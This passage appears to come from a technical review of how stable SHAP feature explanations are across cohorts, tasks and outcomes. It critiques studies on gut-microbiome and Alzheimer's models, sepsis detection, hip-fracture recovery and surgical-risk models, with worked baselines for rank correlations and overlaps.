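A seemingly simpler way to find a feature's direction is to average its SHAP values, keeping their signs, and see whether the result is positive or negative. In a linear model, this average is

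$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_i\,(x_{ki} - \bar x_i) = w_i\,(\bar x_i^{\text{explained}} - \bar x_i^{\text{background}})$$

where $n$ is the number of people explained. The sign depends on the coefficient, but also on whether the people explained have more or less of the feature than the background does.

Suppose a model gives a genus a coefficient of +0.5, so in every cohort it predicts a higher risk of Alzheimer's for people who have more of the genus. The genus has an average value of 2 in the three cohorts that serve as background and 1 in the cohort being explained. Its mean SHAP value is then 0.5 × (1 − 2) = −0.5. This value is negative only because the genus is less abundant in the explained cohort, but it could be mistaken for a sign that the genus protects against Alzheimer's.

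When the background data and the people whose predictions are explained come from the same cohort, a feature's mean SHAP value is close to zero and its sign is mostly noise. In ten-fold cross-validation, some left-out folds have a higher average feature value than the other nine and some have a lower one. If the folds are equal in size and all have the same coefficient, these differences cancel exactly. Any remaining mean SHAP value comes from small variations in fold size and coefficient.

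*Akkermansia*, for example, had a positive coefficient in all ten folds of all four cohorts, so more *Akkermansia* always meant a higher predicted risk. But its mean SHAP value was negative in Zhuang 2018 and Ling 2020 and positive in the other two. A researcher relying on mean SHAP values would have wrongly reported that the direction of its effect on predicted risk differed between cohorts. For logistic regression, looking for opposite signs in the mean SHAP values would have flagged 12 genera, compared with the eight that Chakravarthy found from the coefficients.

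*Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025) ranks the features of cancer-risk models by the sum of their signed SHAP values in each fold, on the hypothesis that features whose direction varies across patients may be unreliable. But in a linear model, positive and negative SHAP values largely cancel, so a strong, perfectly consistent risk factor would have a sum near zero and could rank below a weak one. Tree models can have larger sums because of interactions between features, but those sums don't measure consistency either.

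Plotting a feature's SHAP values against the feature's own values avoids the problem. In a linear model, the points lie on a line with slope $w_i$, and changing the background only moves the line up or down. In a tree model, the plot may rise in one range and fall in another, and then the feature has no single direction.

### Changes far from the patient

A patient's explanation can also change because of what the model predicts for very different patients. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with simulated data on three groups of patients, A (1,000 members), B (5,000) and C (5,000). In the first dataset, every patient's outcome is $X_1 + 0.2X_2$. In the second, this still holds for groups A and B, but group C follows a different formula in which the effect of $X_2$ depends on $X_1$.

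Gajewski and colleagues explained the prediction for a patient at the centre of group A, where both features equal zero. They designed the two datasets so that the prediction and the model's behaviour around this patient would be the same in both. In the first dataset, both features had positive SHAP values. In the second, the SHAP value of $X_1$ was larger and that of $X_2$ was negative. The results were similar whether they explained a trained neural network or the true formulas, so training error didn't cause the difference.

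The change comes from the hybrid patients that SHAP creates to fill in absent features. Nearly half the patients in the data belong to group C, so many of the hybrids are far from the patient being explained, in regions where the model has changed. SHAP also starts from a different average prediction. Gajewski and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that SHAP can give arbitrarily different explanations of two piecewise linear models that are identical near the case being explained.

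They call this an inherent flaw in SHAP. It is a flaw if a doctor wants to know how a small change in blood pressure would affect this patient's risk. But if the doctor wants to know why the patient's risk differs from the average, the explanation should change when other patients' risks change. In either case, adding patients from a new region to a hospital's training data could change the explanations for its existing patients without changing the model's predictions for them or similar patients.

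VARSHAP, their alternative, varies the features only around the patient's own values and measures how much the variance of the prediction falls when each feature is held at its true value. VARSHAP was more consistent than SHAP between the two datasets. In a linear model, the size of a feature's contribution is $w_i^2$ times the variance of the noise added to that feature. Squaring the coefficient removes its sign, so the result doesn't show whether a feature raised or lowered the patient's risk. VARSHAP also isn't completely local, because it scales the noise by each feature's variance in the whole training set.

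### Moving a model without retraining it

Some studies report much better agreement between cohorts than Chakravarthy found, but they explain a single model on two datasets. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pulse waveform morphology encodes haemodynamic signatures of impending stroke*, trained a model on 176 intensive-care patients and applied it unchanged to 154 emergency patients at another hospital. The Spearman correlation between the two importance rankings of 17 pulse features was 0.865. *ToxiFusion*, a classifier of toxic peptides, had a correlation of 0.999 over 676 features when its developers explained it on two datasets, and 19 of the top 20 features were the same.

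In the linear formula, the coefficients are identical in both hospitals, so the rankings can differ only because the features are distributed differently. SHAP doesn't use the true outcomes, so the correlation could be just as high even if the model's predictions were useless in the second hospital. The ToxiFusion paper states that a separately trained model might not recover the same ranking. Chakravarthy's comparison is a stricter test because each cohort has its own coefficients.

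Even a fixed model can produce very different importance rankings if the new data are unusual enough. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest and a neural network on 5,396 matches from the top five European leagues to predict goal difference from 17 event counts, such as passes and tackles. They then applied the models, without retraining, to 17 matches played by a Taiwanese university team. The rankings were similar across the elite leagues, but much less similar between those leagues and the university matches. In the neural network, for example, saves rose from eighth place to second.

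They also trained each model with five random seeds and compared SHAP rankings with those from the Counterfactual Impact Score (CIS). CIS moves one feature at a time towards a target based on elite matches and records how much the prediction changes. The table gives average Spearman correlations.

| Comparison | Model | Elite matches | University matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP rankings from different seeds | Random forest | 0.990 | 0.988 |
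| SHAP rankings from different seeds | Neural network | 0.909 | 0.231 |
| SHAP against CIS | Random forest | 0.932 | 0.420 |
| SHAP against CIS | Neural network | 0.826 | 0.323 |

The random forest's SHAP rankings were as stable on university matches as on elite ones. This doesn't fit Tsai and colleagues' suggestion that unstable explanations are a sign that university football lacks a settled hierarchy of what matters. A more likely reason for the instability is that random forests and neural networks handle unfamiliar data differently. A random forest's predictions level off outside the range of its training data, whereas neural networks with different seeds can agree on familiar matches and diverge on unfamiliar ones.

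The new ranking may also reflect how far the university team was from elite averages, because the SHAP background consisted of elite matches. Suppose a linear model adds 0.01 goals per pass, elite teams average 400 passes, and the university team makes 200 in every match. Passing then has an importance of 0.01 × (400 − 200) = 2 goals, even though the team passes just as often when it loses as when it wins. Some of the university matches also differed in length, which would affect most of the counts.

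No model in the study was trained on university matches, and Tsai and colleagues don't report how well the models predicted them. The rankings therefore describe how models trained on elite matches respond to university data, so a coach has good reason not to rely on them. Finding out what wins university matches would require a model trained on such matches, and 17 matches from one team are too few to train one.

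### Holding out intensive-care units

Taparugssanagorn, Särestöniemi and colleagues (2026), in *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning*, retrained their models and reported a SHAP rank correlation of 0.91 (standard deviation 0.03). Their best model, a neural network, predicts sepsis up to six hours ahead from 40 variables. They trained it both on cross-validation folds and with whole intensive-care units held out, and concluded that it does not rely on artifacts of particular folds or units.

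The 0.91 average combines both kinds of test, so it doesn't isolate the effect of changing the unit. The dataset identifies only two units. If the average covered five ordinary folds and two held-out units, there would be 21 pairs of rankings, and only one pair would compare models trained on different units. Even a correlation of zero for that pair would lower the average by less than 0.05.

The correlation also covers only the top ten features, so it may miss changes lower in the ranking. Another reason for caution is that the model's reported recall, F1-score and area under the precision–recall curve are exactly the same with a unit held out as in the main test, although the text describes modest reductions across all models.

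Sepsis explanations may well be more stable than those based on gut bacteria. The sepsis dataset has 40,336 patients, about a thousand for each variable, while each microbiome cohort has fewer people than genera. Hospitals also measure heart rate and blood pressure in a much more standardized way than laboratories measure bacteria. But moving between two units within the same hospital systems is a much smaller change than moving to a new country with a different sequencing machine.

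The sepsis data would allow a harder test. Taparugssanagorn and colleagues describe the records as coming from three hospital systems, but Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2020), who organized the competition that released the data, report in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* that the public records come from two. They kept a third system's data hidden, and the competitors' algorithms generally did much worse on it. Researchers could train one model on each of the two public systems and compare the models' SHAP rankings. They could then compare two models trained on separate halves of the same system to see how much of the disagreement comes from changing hospitals.

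## Diagnosis and prognosis of Alzheimer's disease

Models could use the same patient records to identify who has Alzheimer's disease now and predict who will have it in four years. Guillén and Frias-Martinez (2026), in *Enhancing SHAP Explainability for Diagnostic and Prognostic ML Models in Alzheimer's Disease*, trained models for both tasks and compared their SHAP rankings. They conclude that the explanations transfer from diagnosis to prognosis.

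Guillén and Frias-Martinez present this as a gap in the literature, saying that studies of explanation stability typically alter or resample the data within a single task. That fairly describes the work by Meyer, Chakravarthy and others, but the source they cite doesn't support it. In *Explainable machine learning models for early Alzheimer's disease detection*, Soladoye, Aderinto and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2,149 patients from a public Kaggle dataset to predict who had the disease, then compared SHAP with LIME on a few patients. They also report a SHAP value of 101 for one patient's systolic blood pressure, which is presumably the blood pressure itself. They studied a single task but didn't test whether the explanations stayed stable under noise or retraining, and one study can't show what is typical. Lombardi and colleagues, whom Guillén and Frias-Martinez cite for another point,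 would have been a better example because they at least retrained their models on resampled data.

### Eight models from one registry

The data come from the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC), which collects records from Alzheimer's research centres across the United States. They cover 53,318 participants and 195,196 visits. Clinicians had classified the participants as having normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment (MCI) or dementia. MCI is a measurable cognitive decline that leaves a person largely independent.

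The diagnosis models predict a person's group at the time of the visit, and the prognosis models predict the group four years after the first visit. Each task has four versions, one for each pair of groups and one for all three groups. Guillén and Frias-Martinez used PyCaret, a tool that tries many kinds of model, and kept the best one for each version. Extra trees, a close relative of the random forest, was the best model for four of the eight versions.

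| Groups | Diagnosis model | Visits | AUC | Prognosis model | Cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal / Alzheimer's | XGBoost | 152,523 | 0.998 | LightGBM | 3,953 | 0.976 |
| Normal / MCI | XGBoost | 129,039 | 0.956 | Extra trees | 2,551 | 0.884 |
| MCI / Alzheimer's | XGBoost | 91,696 | 0.961 | Extra trees | 2,898 | 0.943 |
| All three | Extra trees | 186,629 | 0.960 | Extra trees | 4,701 | 0.915 |

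The "Alzheimer's" group may include people with other kinds of dementia. Guillén and Frias-Martinez say they classified participants using the variable NACCUDSD. According to NACC's guide for researchers, this variable records only how impaired a person is, and identifying people with Alzheimer's dementia requires a second variable that records the cause.

The accuracy and recall reported for the prognosis models are inconsistent. Accuracy is the average of the groups' recalls, weighted by group size, so it can't be lower than the lowest recall, but it is in all four models. For MCI against Alzheimer's, for example, recall is 0.994 in both groups and accuracy is 0.902. The two measures may come from different sets of cases.

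### Agreement between diagnosis and prognosis

The next table compares each diagnosis model with the prognosis model for the same groups. The last column uses the models' own feature-importance scores instead of SHAP.

| Groups | SHAP: Spearman | SHAP: Kendall's tau | SHAP: top-10 Jaccard | SHAP: top-20 Jaccard | Feature importance: Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal / Alzheimer's | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.40 | −0.26 |
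| Normal / MCI | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| MCI / Alzheimer's | 0.87 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.72 | −0.60 |
| All three | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.93 |

The abstract describes the agreement between SHAP rankings as high for all classifiers, with correlations from 0.61 to 0.94. However, the table includes a correlation of 0.39 for normal cognition against MCI, and its highest is 0.91. The discussion gives a narrower range, 0.87 to 0.94, which fits only two of the four comparisons.

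The last column nearly reverses the pattern, with feature-importance rankings disagreeing where the SHAP rankings agree best, and vice versa. These correlations may rest on very few features, since three of the four pairs of top-10 importance lists share only about six. If so, −0.26 would mean little, because correlations between random rankings of six features have a standard deviation of 0.45. But someone who looked only at feature importance would have drawn different conclusions about which explanations transfer.

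Guillén and Frias-Martinez also report that every shared feature pushed predictions in the same direction in both tasks. They took the direction from the sign of the mean SHAP value. That sign can change even when the feature's effect doesn't, as happened with *Akkermansia* in the gut-bacteria study. In the models for all three groups, each feature also has a separate SHAP value for each group, and Guillén and Frias-Martinez don't explain which one they used.

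The average change in a feature's importance was between 0.012 and 0.022, which the authors call minimal. Whether that is small depends on the units and on how many features the average covers. In the comparison covering all three groups, both the diagnosis and prognosis models are extra trees, whose SHAP values are normally in probabilities. A mean change of 0.018 over the 28 features they share adds up to 0.50, while raising a prediction from an average of one third to certainty takes SHAP values that add up to 0.67. In two of the other comparisons, the prognosis model is extra trees but the diagnosis model is XGBoost, whose SHAP values are in log-odds by default, so subtracting one model's values from the other's makes no sense unless the authors converted them to the same units.

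### Changing the groups instead of the date

Guillén and Frias-Martinez also compared models within each task to see whether explanations stay the same when the groups change. The table gives Spearman correlations between SHAP rankings.

| Models compared | Diagnosis | Prognosis |
|---|---|---|
| Normal / Alzheimer's and normal / MCI | 0.49 | −0.14 |
| Normal / Alzheimer's and MCI / Alzheimer's | 0.92 | 0.79 |
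| Normal / Alzheimer's and all three | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Normal / MCI and MCI / Alzheimer's | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| MCI / Alzheimer's and all three | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The SHAP rankings for distinguishing normal cognition from Alzheimer's were almost the same for diagnosis and four-year prognosis, with a correlation of 0.91. When MCI replaced Alzheimer's in the four-year prognosis, the correlation between the old and new rankings was −0.14. The choice of groups can therefore affect the ranking more than the choice between diagnosis and prognosis. Changing the groups also changes the label, so these comparisons also test stability across tasks, although the paper counts them as stability within a task.

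The diagnosis result of 0.49 is the easiest to interpret. Both models use XGBoost, the same 37 features, and the same visits by people with normal cognition. The main difference is that one model distinguishes these people from Alzheimer's patients and the other from MCI patients, so different features may well matter. For example, trouble paying bills helps to identify dementia but is less useful for identifying MCI, because most people with MCI still manage their own affairs.

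Four models form six pairs, but the table has only five. It omits the correlation between the model that separates normal cognition from MCI and the model that separates all three groups. Every low correlation in the table involves the first of these models, so the missing one could be low as well.

Guillén and Frias-Martinez attribute the negative correlation to the weak and varied signs of early disease rather than to unstable explanations. They may be right, but they also treat high correlations as evidence that the explanations are robust. If low correlations are due only to the disease, no result could count against their method.

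### Ratings close to the diagnosis

The models that distinguish normal cognition from Alzheimer's use only eight clinical features, the same eight in both tasks. Four are Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR) scores for memory, orientation, judgment and community affairs. The other four come from a questionnaire and cover paying bills, doing taxes, paying attention and travelling. The models do not use age or education.

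A clinician assigns the CDR scores after interviewing the patient and a caregiver, and the scores contain almost the same information as the diagnosis. NACC notes that some researchers define the groups by the overall CDR score, with 0 for normal cognition, 0.5 for MCI and 1 or more for dementia. Few participants have a CDR score that seems to contradict their diagnosis. The diagnosis model has mostly learned how clinicians turn their own ratings into a diagnosis, so its AUC of 0.998 and the high rank of the CDR scores are unsurprising.

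If most people stay in the same group for four years, the ratings that dominate diagnosis will also dominate prognosis. For example, if 80% stay, a prognosis model that repeats today's diagnosis is right 80% of the time and has the same SHAP values as the diagnosis model. The explanations agree perfectly only because the prognosis model predicts no change for anyone, so it can't identify who will get worse. Guillén and Frias-Martinez don't report how many people changed groups.

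The clinical ratings account for 56% to 89% of the total SHAP importance in the eight models, but their share changes between tasks. For MCI against Alzheimer's, the CDR scores account for 51% of the importance in diagnosis and 38% in prognosis, although both top-10 lists contain the same features.

### Visit codes and genotyping batches

The other 29 of the 37 diagnosis features for normal cognition against Alzheimer's are codes for visit types, languages and genetic datasets. Such codes make up 44 of the 52 features in the corresponding prognosis model. Guillén and Frias-Martinez warn that the visit codes reflect how the centres collect data rather than how the disease works, so their stability may have no clinical meaning. The same warning applies to most of the other codes.

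ATRI Biostats' *uds_ftldlbd*, the documentation for a version of these data, lists four visit codes, which separate first visits from follow-ups and in-person visits from telephone ones. NACC explains that a relative or other companion completes a telephone visit when the participant can't attend. The code for a telephone follow-up may help predict dementia because very ill people are less able to travel.

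Visit codes account for up to 8% of the importance in diagnosis and 0% in all four prognosis models. (The paper's text reports a slight increase, which contradicts its table.) Prognosis uses only first visits, so the code hardly varies and can contribute little to the predictions. The drop therefore probably has nothing to do with the disease.

The language codes also reflect how the data were recorded. One feature, MOCALANX4.0, is supposed to give the language of a cognitive test, but NACC uses −4 for questions missing from a version of its forms, so the feature probably marks visits from before NACC adopted the test. The diagnosis models also have separate features for tests recorded as "mandarin" and "mandairin".

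The genetic features matter more, because Guillén and Frias-Martinez conclude that genetic information becomes more predictive over the longer term. Its share of the importance rises from 25% to 33% for MCI against Alzheimer's, and from 22% to 35% for all three groups. These features probably record which study or batch a person's DNA was in, not what the DNA contained. They have names such as "adc 7", "exome1" and "ng00022", and according to NACC's *Genetic and genomic data*, NACC's main file indicates which participants have genetic data, while a separate repository holds the genomic data. Guillén and Frias-Martinez, however, describe some of the features as showing whether a patient has known risk variants.

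Batch membership can still reveal the diagnosis. EGA's *Alzheimer's Disease Genetics Consortium (ADGC) Genome Wide Association Study* reports that one of these studies enrolled people with confirmed Alzheimer's disease and older people with normal cognition, and required documentation that the living controls did not have MCI. OmicsDI adds that the consortium genotyped the samples in separate batches. Someone in one of these batches is therefore less likely to have MCI. This fits the SHAP values, because the genetic share is higher for MCI against Alzheimer's than for normal cognition against Alzheimer's, where it is 15% or 16%. It fits normal cognition against MCI less well, since the genetic share is only 14% in diagnosis and 19% in prognosis.

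For prognosis, these features may also leak information from the future. The researchers downloaded the file in March 2025, and some of the confirmed cases in the genetic study came from autopsies. If a batch code depends on a diagnosis made years after the first visit, the model is using information that was not available at that visit.

### How much agreement these features would produce anyway

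Two models can have similar rankings just because both rely more on clinical ratings than on administrative codes. The models for normal cognition against Alzheimer's share 27 features, of which eight are clinical ratings and 19 are codes. Suppose that both models rank all eight ratings above all 19 codes, but the order within each group is random. The average Spearman correlation is then

$$\frac{3ab}{n^2-1} = \frac{3 \times 8 \times 19}{27^2-1} = 0.63$$

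where $a$ and $b$ are the sizes of the two groups and $n$ is their total. For the models that distinguish all three groups, which share 28 features, the formula gives 0.61. This is exactly the correlation that Guillén and Frias-Martinez found. Two models could reach it by agreeing only that a clinician's rating is a better predictor than a batch number. The 0.91 for normal cognition against Alzheimer's is well above this level, so those two models agree on more than that. The 0.39 for normal cognition against MCI is below it.

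The top-20 overlaps need a different baseline. The reported values are impossible for two lists of 20, because sharing 11 features gives a Jaccard overlap of 0.38 and sharing 12 gives 0.43, with nothing in between that could be 0.40. They do fit lists of 19 features with 11, 12, 16 and 12 in common, if the authors cut off the later decimals instead of rounding. One column in the paper has the heading "J@19", which supports this reading. (The top-10 overlap of 0.70 is impossible too, since eight shared features give 0.67 and nine give 0.82.)

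The table shows how many features two lists of 19 would share on average for normal cognition against Alzheimer's, under three assumptions.

| Assumption | Shared features | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both lists are random draws from the 27 shared features | 13.4 | 0.54 |
| Each list is a random draw from its own model's features (37 and 52) | 5.1 | 0.15 |
| As in the previous row, but both lists include all eight clinical ratings | 9.8 | 0.35 |
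| Reported result | 11 | 0.40 |

The first assumption follows the paper's statement that it compares models on their shared features unless noted otherwise. The reported overlap would then be below chance and the lowest possible, since two lists of 19 drawn from the same 27 features must share at least 11. Such a low overlap is hard to believe when the clinical ratings rank high in both models, so the lists probably included features that only one model had.

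In that case, 11 shared features is about twice what random lists would give. But once both lists contain the eight clinical ratings, filling the remaining places at random would give at least 11 shared features about a quarter of the time. The overlap is therefore little evidence that the two models agree on anything beyond the ratings. The top-10 lists share eight features, which could also be just the clinical ratings.

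Limiting the correlations to shared features can also hide disagreement. The prognosis model for normal cognition against Alzheimer's has 25 features that the diagnosis model lacks, nearly all of them genetic batch codes. Even if one of these were the prognosis model's most important feature, the Spearman correlation over the shared features could still be 1.

### No retrained models for comparison

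The researchers trained one model for each version of each task. They used ten-fold cross-validation to choose the models but report no SHAP rankings from the separate folds and no confidence intervals for the correlations. Readers therefore cannot tell how much the rankings would change if the researchers retrained a model for the same task on another sample.

This matters most for distinguishing normal cognition from MCI, where the prognosis data include only 748 people with MCI, compared with 34,106 MCI visits for diagnosis. The reported correlation between the two tasks is 0.39. If two prognosis models trained on different halves of the data had a correlation of only 0.4, changing the task would have had almost no effect. If they had a correlation of 0.9, changing from diagnosis to prognosis, or another difference between the models, would have had a large effect.

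One of those differences is the algorithm, which changes along with the task in three of the four comparisons. All eight models are built from decision trees, so, going by Thackshanaramana's results, their rankings may agree better than if one had been a logistic regression. But the algorithm doesn't explain all the variation, because for prognosis the two extra-trees models, for normal cognition against MCI and for MCI against Alzheimer's, correlate at only 0.28, while LightGBM and extra trees reach 0.79 on another pair. Using one algorithm throughout and training the diagnosis models on samples as small as the prognosis data would separate the effects of algorithm and sample size from that of the task.

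The two tasks also draw on the same registry, and the first visits used for prognosis are probably among the diagnosis visits. Each model's data was split separately so that no person's visits appeared in both its training and test sets, but the same person's data could still have been used to train both a diagnosis model and a prognosis model. These people make up only a small part of the diagnosis data, but the shared clinics, forms and rating habits affect all of it. NACC advises researchers to treat the participants as a series of clinical cases, because recruitment differs between centres. Agreement within this registry may therefore not hold for patients elsewhere.

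### Severity now and severity later

Guillén and Frias-Martinez acknowledge that their prognosis models rely mainly on how impaired a person already is. They call Alzheimer's disease autoregressive, meaning that a patient's later condition depends strongly on the present one. In their view, this limits what the models can show about how the disease progresses, but it doesn't make the explanations wrong or the predictions useless for assessing near-term risk.

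This is a good reply to the complaint that the prognosis explanations look too much like the diagnosis explanations. A doctor predicting a patient's condition in four years should start with the patient's condition today, and an accurate explanation of a model that does the same should rank the CDR scores high. But then the agreement comes from the disease and the choice of features, and it would be a mistake to expect it for an outcome that depends less on present severity. Guillén and Frias-Martinez warn against treating the results as "universal task-independent properties of SHAP" and note that they used only structured clinical data, without brain scans.

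A harder test would include only people who had MCI at their first visit and have the model predict which of them would have Alzheimer's disease four years later. Everyone would start with the same diagnosis, so the model could not do well just by repeating it. The CDR scores might still matter, since some people with MCI are closer to dementia than others. A feature ranking that still matched the diagnosis model's would be much better evidence that the features that identify the disease also predict who will develop it.

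## Different outcomes predicted for the same patients

In the Alzheimer's comparison, the algorithm and the set of patients often changed along with the task. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Functional and Pain Recovery*, kept both fixed. They studied 88 people hospitalized in Taiwan for rehabilitation after hip-fracture surgery. They used 21 features recorded on admission, including age, other illnesses, bone density and blood tests, to predict whether each person would improve in each of three ways by discharge, about two weeks later.

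| Outcome | Improvement required | Patients who improved | AUC of the three models | Leading features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily activities | At least 25 points on a 100-point scale | 46 of 88 | 0.60–0.67 | Blood urea nitrogen, age, haemoglobin, sodium |
| Hip function | At least 40 points on a 100-point scale | 23 of 88 | 0.60–0.67 | ALT (a liver enzyme), cardiovascular disease, blood urea nitrogen, age |
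| Pain | At least 3 points less on a scale from 0 to 10 | 57 of 88 | 0.52–0.57 | Bone density, platelet count, sodium, age |

The three models were a logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost, each with the same settings for every outcome. The SHAP analysis covers only the random forest and XGBoost.

### How often the same features came back

Chen and colleagues repeated five-fold cross-validation ten times, which gave 50 splits. In each split they trained the models on about 70 patients, ran TreeSHAP on the other 18 or so, and ranked the features. They recorded how often each feature ranked in the top five. A feature ranked at random would do so in 24% of splits (5/21).

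For daily activities, haemoglobin and age ranked in the top five in at least 86% of splits with both kinds of model, and blood urea nitrogen did so in 98% with the random forest. For hip function, the highest rate for ALT and cardiovascular disease was 88%, also with the random forest. For pain, the article's text reports no percentages, only that bone density, platelet count, sodium and age consistently dominated.

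That description of pain doesn't match the study's ranking table, where bone density is first for the random forest but outside the top five for XGBoost. Platelet count's ranking also depended on the algorithm. For daily activities, it was in the top five in 90% of splits with XGBoost and 32% with the random forest, hardly more often than a random feature would be. It is still fifth in the random forest's overall ranking.

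### Overlap between the three outcomes

Daily activities and hip function share two of their six distinct leading features, blood urea nitrogen and age, so their Jaccard overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. Daily activities and pain share age and sodium, which also gives 0.33. Hip function and pain share only age, so their overlap is 1/7, or 0.14.

Two random lists of four from 21 features would have an average overlap of 0.12, and about 15% of such pairs would share at least two features. But the real lists probably draw on fewer features, because five of the illnesses affected six patients or fewer, and tree models tend to favour continuous measurements, which offer more places to split. Every feature in the study's top-five lists is continuous except cardiovascular disease. If we count only that and the 11 continuous features, two random lists of four would share 1.3 features on average, compared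 with 1.7 for the actual lists.

The figures also depend on which list of top features we use. With XGBoost's own top four for pain (sodium, haemoglobin, platelet count and age), the overlap with the leading features for daily activities rises from 0.33 to 0.60.

The top-five lists allow a fairer comparison. The overlap between the random forest and XGBoost is 1.00 for daily activities, 0.67 for hip function and 0.43 for pain, an average of 0.70. The overlap between different outcomes with the same algorithm averages 0.36, so changing the outcome altered the lists more than changing the algorithm did. This could be because different factors matter for different kinds of recovery. But both algorithms were trained on the same 88 patients, and they may have picked up the same chance patterns, which differed from one outcome to another.

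The hip-function score partly measures pain, yet hip function and pain have the lowest of the three overlaps. This is a reason to doubt that shared features reflect related outcomes.

### Recurring features in weak models

The XGBoost model for pain has an AUC of 0.53, so its predictions are little better than guesses. Yet sodium's average absolute SHAP value in this model is 0.56 log-odds, enough to move a prediction from 50% to 64%. The size of a SHAP value shows how far a feature shifts the model's prediction, whether or not that shift makes the prediction more accurate.

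Chen and colleagues say their stability analysis supports the credibility of the feature associations. I would expect features unrelated to recovery to recur at similar rates.

If all 21 features were unrelated to the outcome, the strongest chance correlation among 88 patients would typically be about 0.23 and the fifth strongest about 0.13. Leaving out a fifth of the patients usually changes a correlation by about 0.05, so the strongest feature would stay in the top five in roughly nine splits out of ten.

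Computing SHAP only for held-out patients doesn't prevent this, because SHAP never uses their true outcomes. Shuffling the outcomes and retraining, as suggested for the gut-bacteria cohorts, would show how often features recur by chance.

Some of the associations look better supported than others. Cardiovascular disease affected 10 of the 23 patients whose hip function improved and 6 of the 65 whose function did not, a difference that is hard to explain by chance alone. Platelet count averaged 222 in patients whose pain improved and 217 in the rest, a small difference given the standard deviation of 82.

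Even a real association may reflect how the study defined recovery more than recovery itself. Chen and colleagues suggest that closer monitoring or medication might explain the odd finding that heart patients did better, but these patients may also have started from a lower score. The outcomes measure gains, and the researchers deliberately left starting scores out of the models. Someone who arrives with a pain score of 2 can't improve by three points, so a feature that marks people who start out worse can look like one that helps them recover.

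### Four complications in half a million operations

A much larger study, *MySurgeryRisk Model Predictions of Postoperative Complications and Mortality* (Ren, Adiyeke and colleagues, 2026), avoids most of the problems with weak models. It used records of 508,097 hospital stays with major surgery at 14 institutions in Florida. Its XGBoost models used 99 features to predict four outcomes: admission to intensive care, mechanical ventilation, acute kidney injury and death in hospital. The AUCs were between 0.92 and 0.95.

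The type of operation was the most important feature for all four outcomes, and the clinician's specialty was second. Disorders of fluids and electrolytes and a general index of other illnesses also ranked high throughout. Other features mattered mainly for particular outcomes, such as age and two measures of kidney function for kidney injury, and clotting disorders and heart failure for death. A doctor would expect these differences, and a kidney-injury model that ignored kidney function would be worse.

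The agreement on first place comes partly from how the feature was encoded. Ren and colleagues replaced each operation's code with the log-odds of the outcome among patients who had that operation. If 10% of patients have kidney injury after an operation and 1% die, the operation's value is −2.2 in the kidney model and −4.6 in the death model. The feature has the same name in all four models but contains different numbers, and each set already summarizes the outcome its model predicts.

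When Ren and colleagues added the surgeon's identity as a feature, it ranked second for almost all outcomes and first for kidney injury. Accuracy and the order of the remaining features barely changed.

*Advancing Digital Precision Medicine for Chronic Fatigue Syndrome* classes a feature as shared if it is a top contributor in 75% of the models for different outcomes, and as specific if it is a top contributor in only a few. By this rule, the source of admission is a shared feature in the surgery study, because it was important for three of the four outcomes. In the hip-fracture study, only age is shared. But the rule doesn't account for chance, and noise usually puts a feature on the list of top contributors for one outcome and not the others. More features will therefore look specific to one outcome when the models are weaker.

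### Why two outcomes need two explanations

Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* that when one model predicts several outcomes, no single explanation of a feature can cover them all and satisfy Shapley's rules. The SHAP values for each outcome therefore have to come from that outcome alone.

To see why, suppose that a group of features $T$ changes the outputs by $c$, a list with one number per outcome, but only when every feature in the group is known. Features outside the group contribute nothing, so they get no share. Those inside are interchangeable, so each gets $c/|T|$. Any value function is a sum of pieces like this, and by Shapley's additivity rule, a feature's total share is the sum of its shares from the pieces. The number for one outcome never affects the share for another at any step.

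The theorem allows explanations for two outcomes to differ but doesn't describe how they are related. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, do this for linear explanations, which multiply each feature's distance from its average by a weight. As in any linear model, these products are SHAP values. Wang and colleagues relate the weights for two tasks by an affine transformation, which multiplies by a matrix and then adds a constant:

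$$\mathbf{w}_T = A\,\mathbf{w}_O + \mathbf{b}$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_O$ holds the weights for the original task and $\mathbf{w}_T$ those for the target task. When only the task changes, they set $\mathbf{b}$ to zero and let $A$ multiply each weight by its own scale, so that $w_T^{(i)} = \kappa_i w_O^{(i)}$. A scale of 1 means the feature has the same effect in both tasks, and a negative scale means it has the opposite effect. They fit both explanations together, with a penalty that pushes the scales towards 1 so people have fewer changes to remember.

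### One patient's diabetes and heart disease scores

Their example is a 50-year-old with no high blood pressure, no chest pain and no relative with diabetes. The table gives the scales from diabetes to heart disease and each feature's contribution to the patient's two risk scores. The diabetes contributions are calculated from the rounded weights.

| Feature | Patient minus average | Diabetes weight | Scale | Heart disease weight | Diabetes contribution | Heart disease contribution |
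|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (years) | −12 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | −6.0 | −9.5 |
| High blood pressure | −0.6 | 5.8 | 1 | 5.8 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| Chest pain | −0.3 | 8.6 | 1.8 | 15 | −2.6 | −5.0 |
| Body mass index | −2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| Average blood sugar (%) | −1.5 | 15 | −0.2 | −3 | −22.5 | +4.4 |
| Relative with diabetes | −0.5 | 7.9 | 0.9 | 7 | −4.0 | −3.5 |

The average score is 54 for diabetes and 32 for heart disease. Adding this patient's SHAP contributions to those averages gives about 14 for each. Low blood sugar accounts for more than half of the reduction in the diabetes score but slightly raises the heart disease score, where age matters most. The Spearman correlation between the two feature rankings is about 0.5. Someone who treated that as a stability score would conclude that the explanations were unreliable, although each correctly breaks down its own score.

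Forcing the explanations to agree would distort the predictions. If we kept the diabetes weights and changed only the average, the patient's heart disease score would be 32 − 39.5, or about −8.

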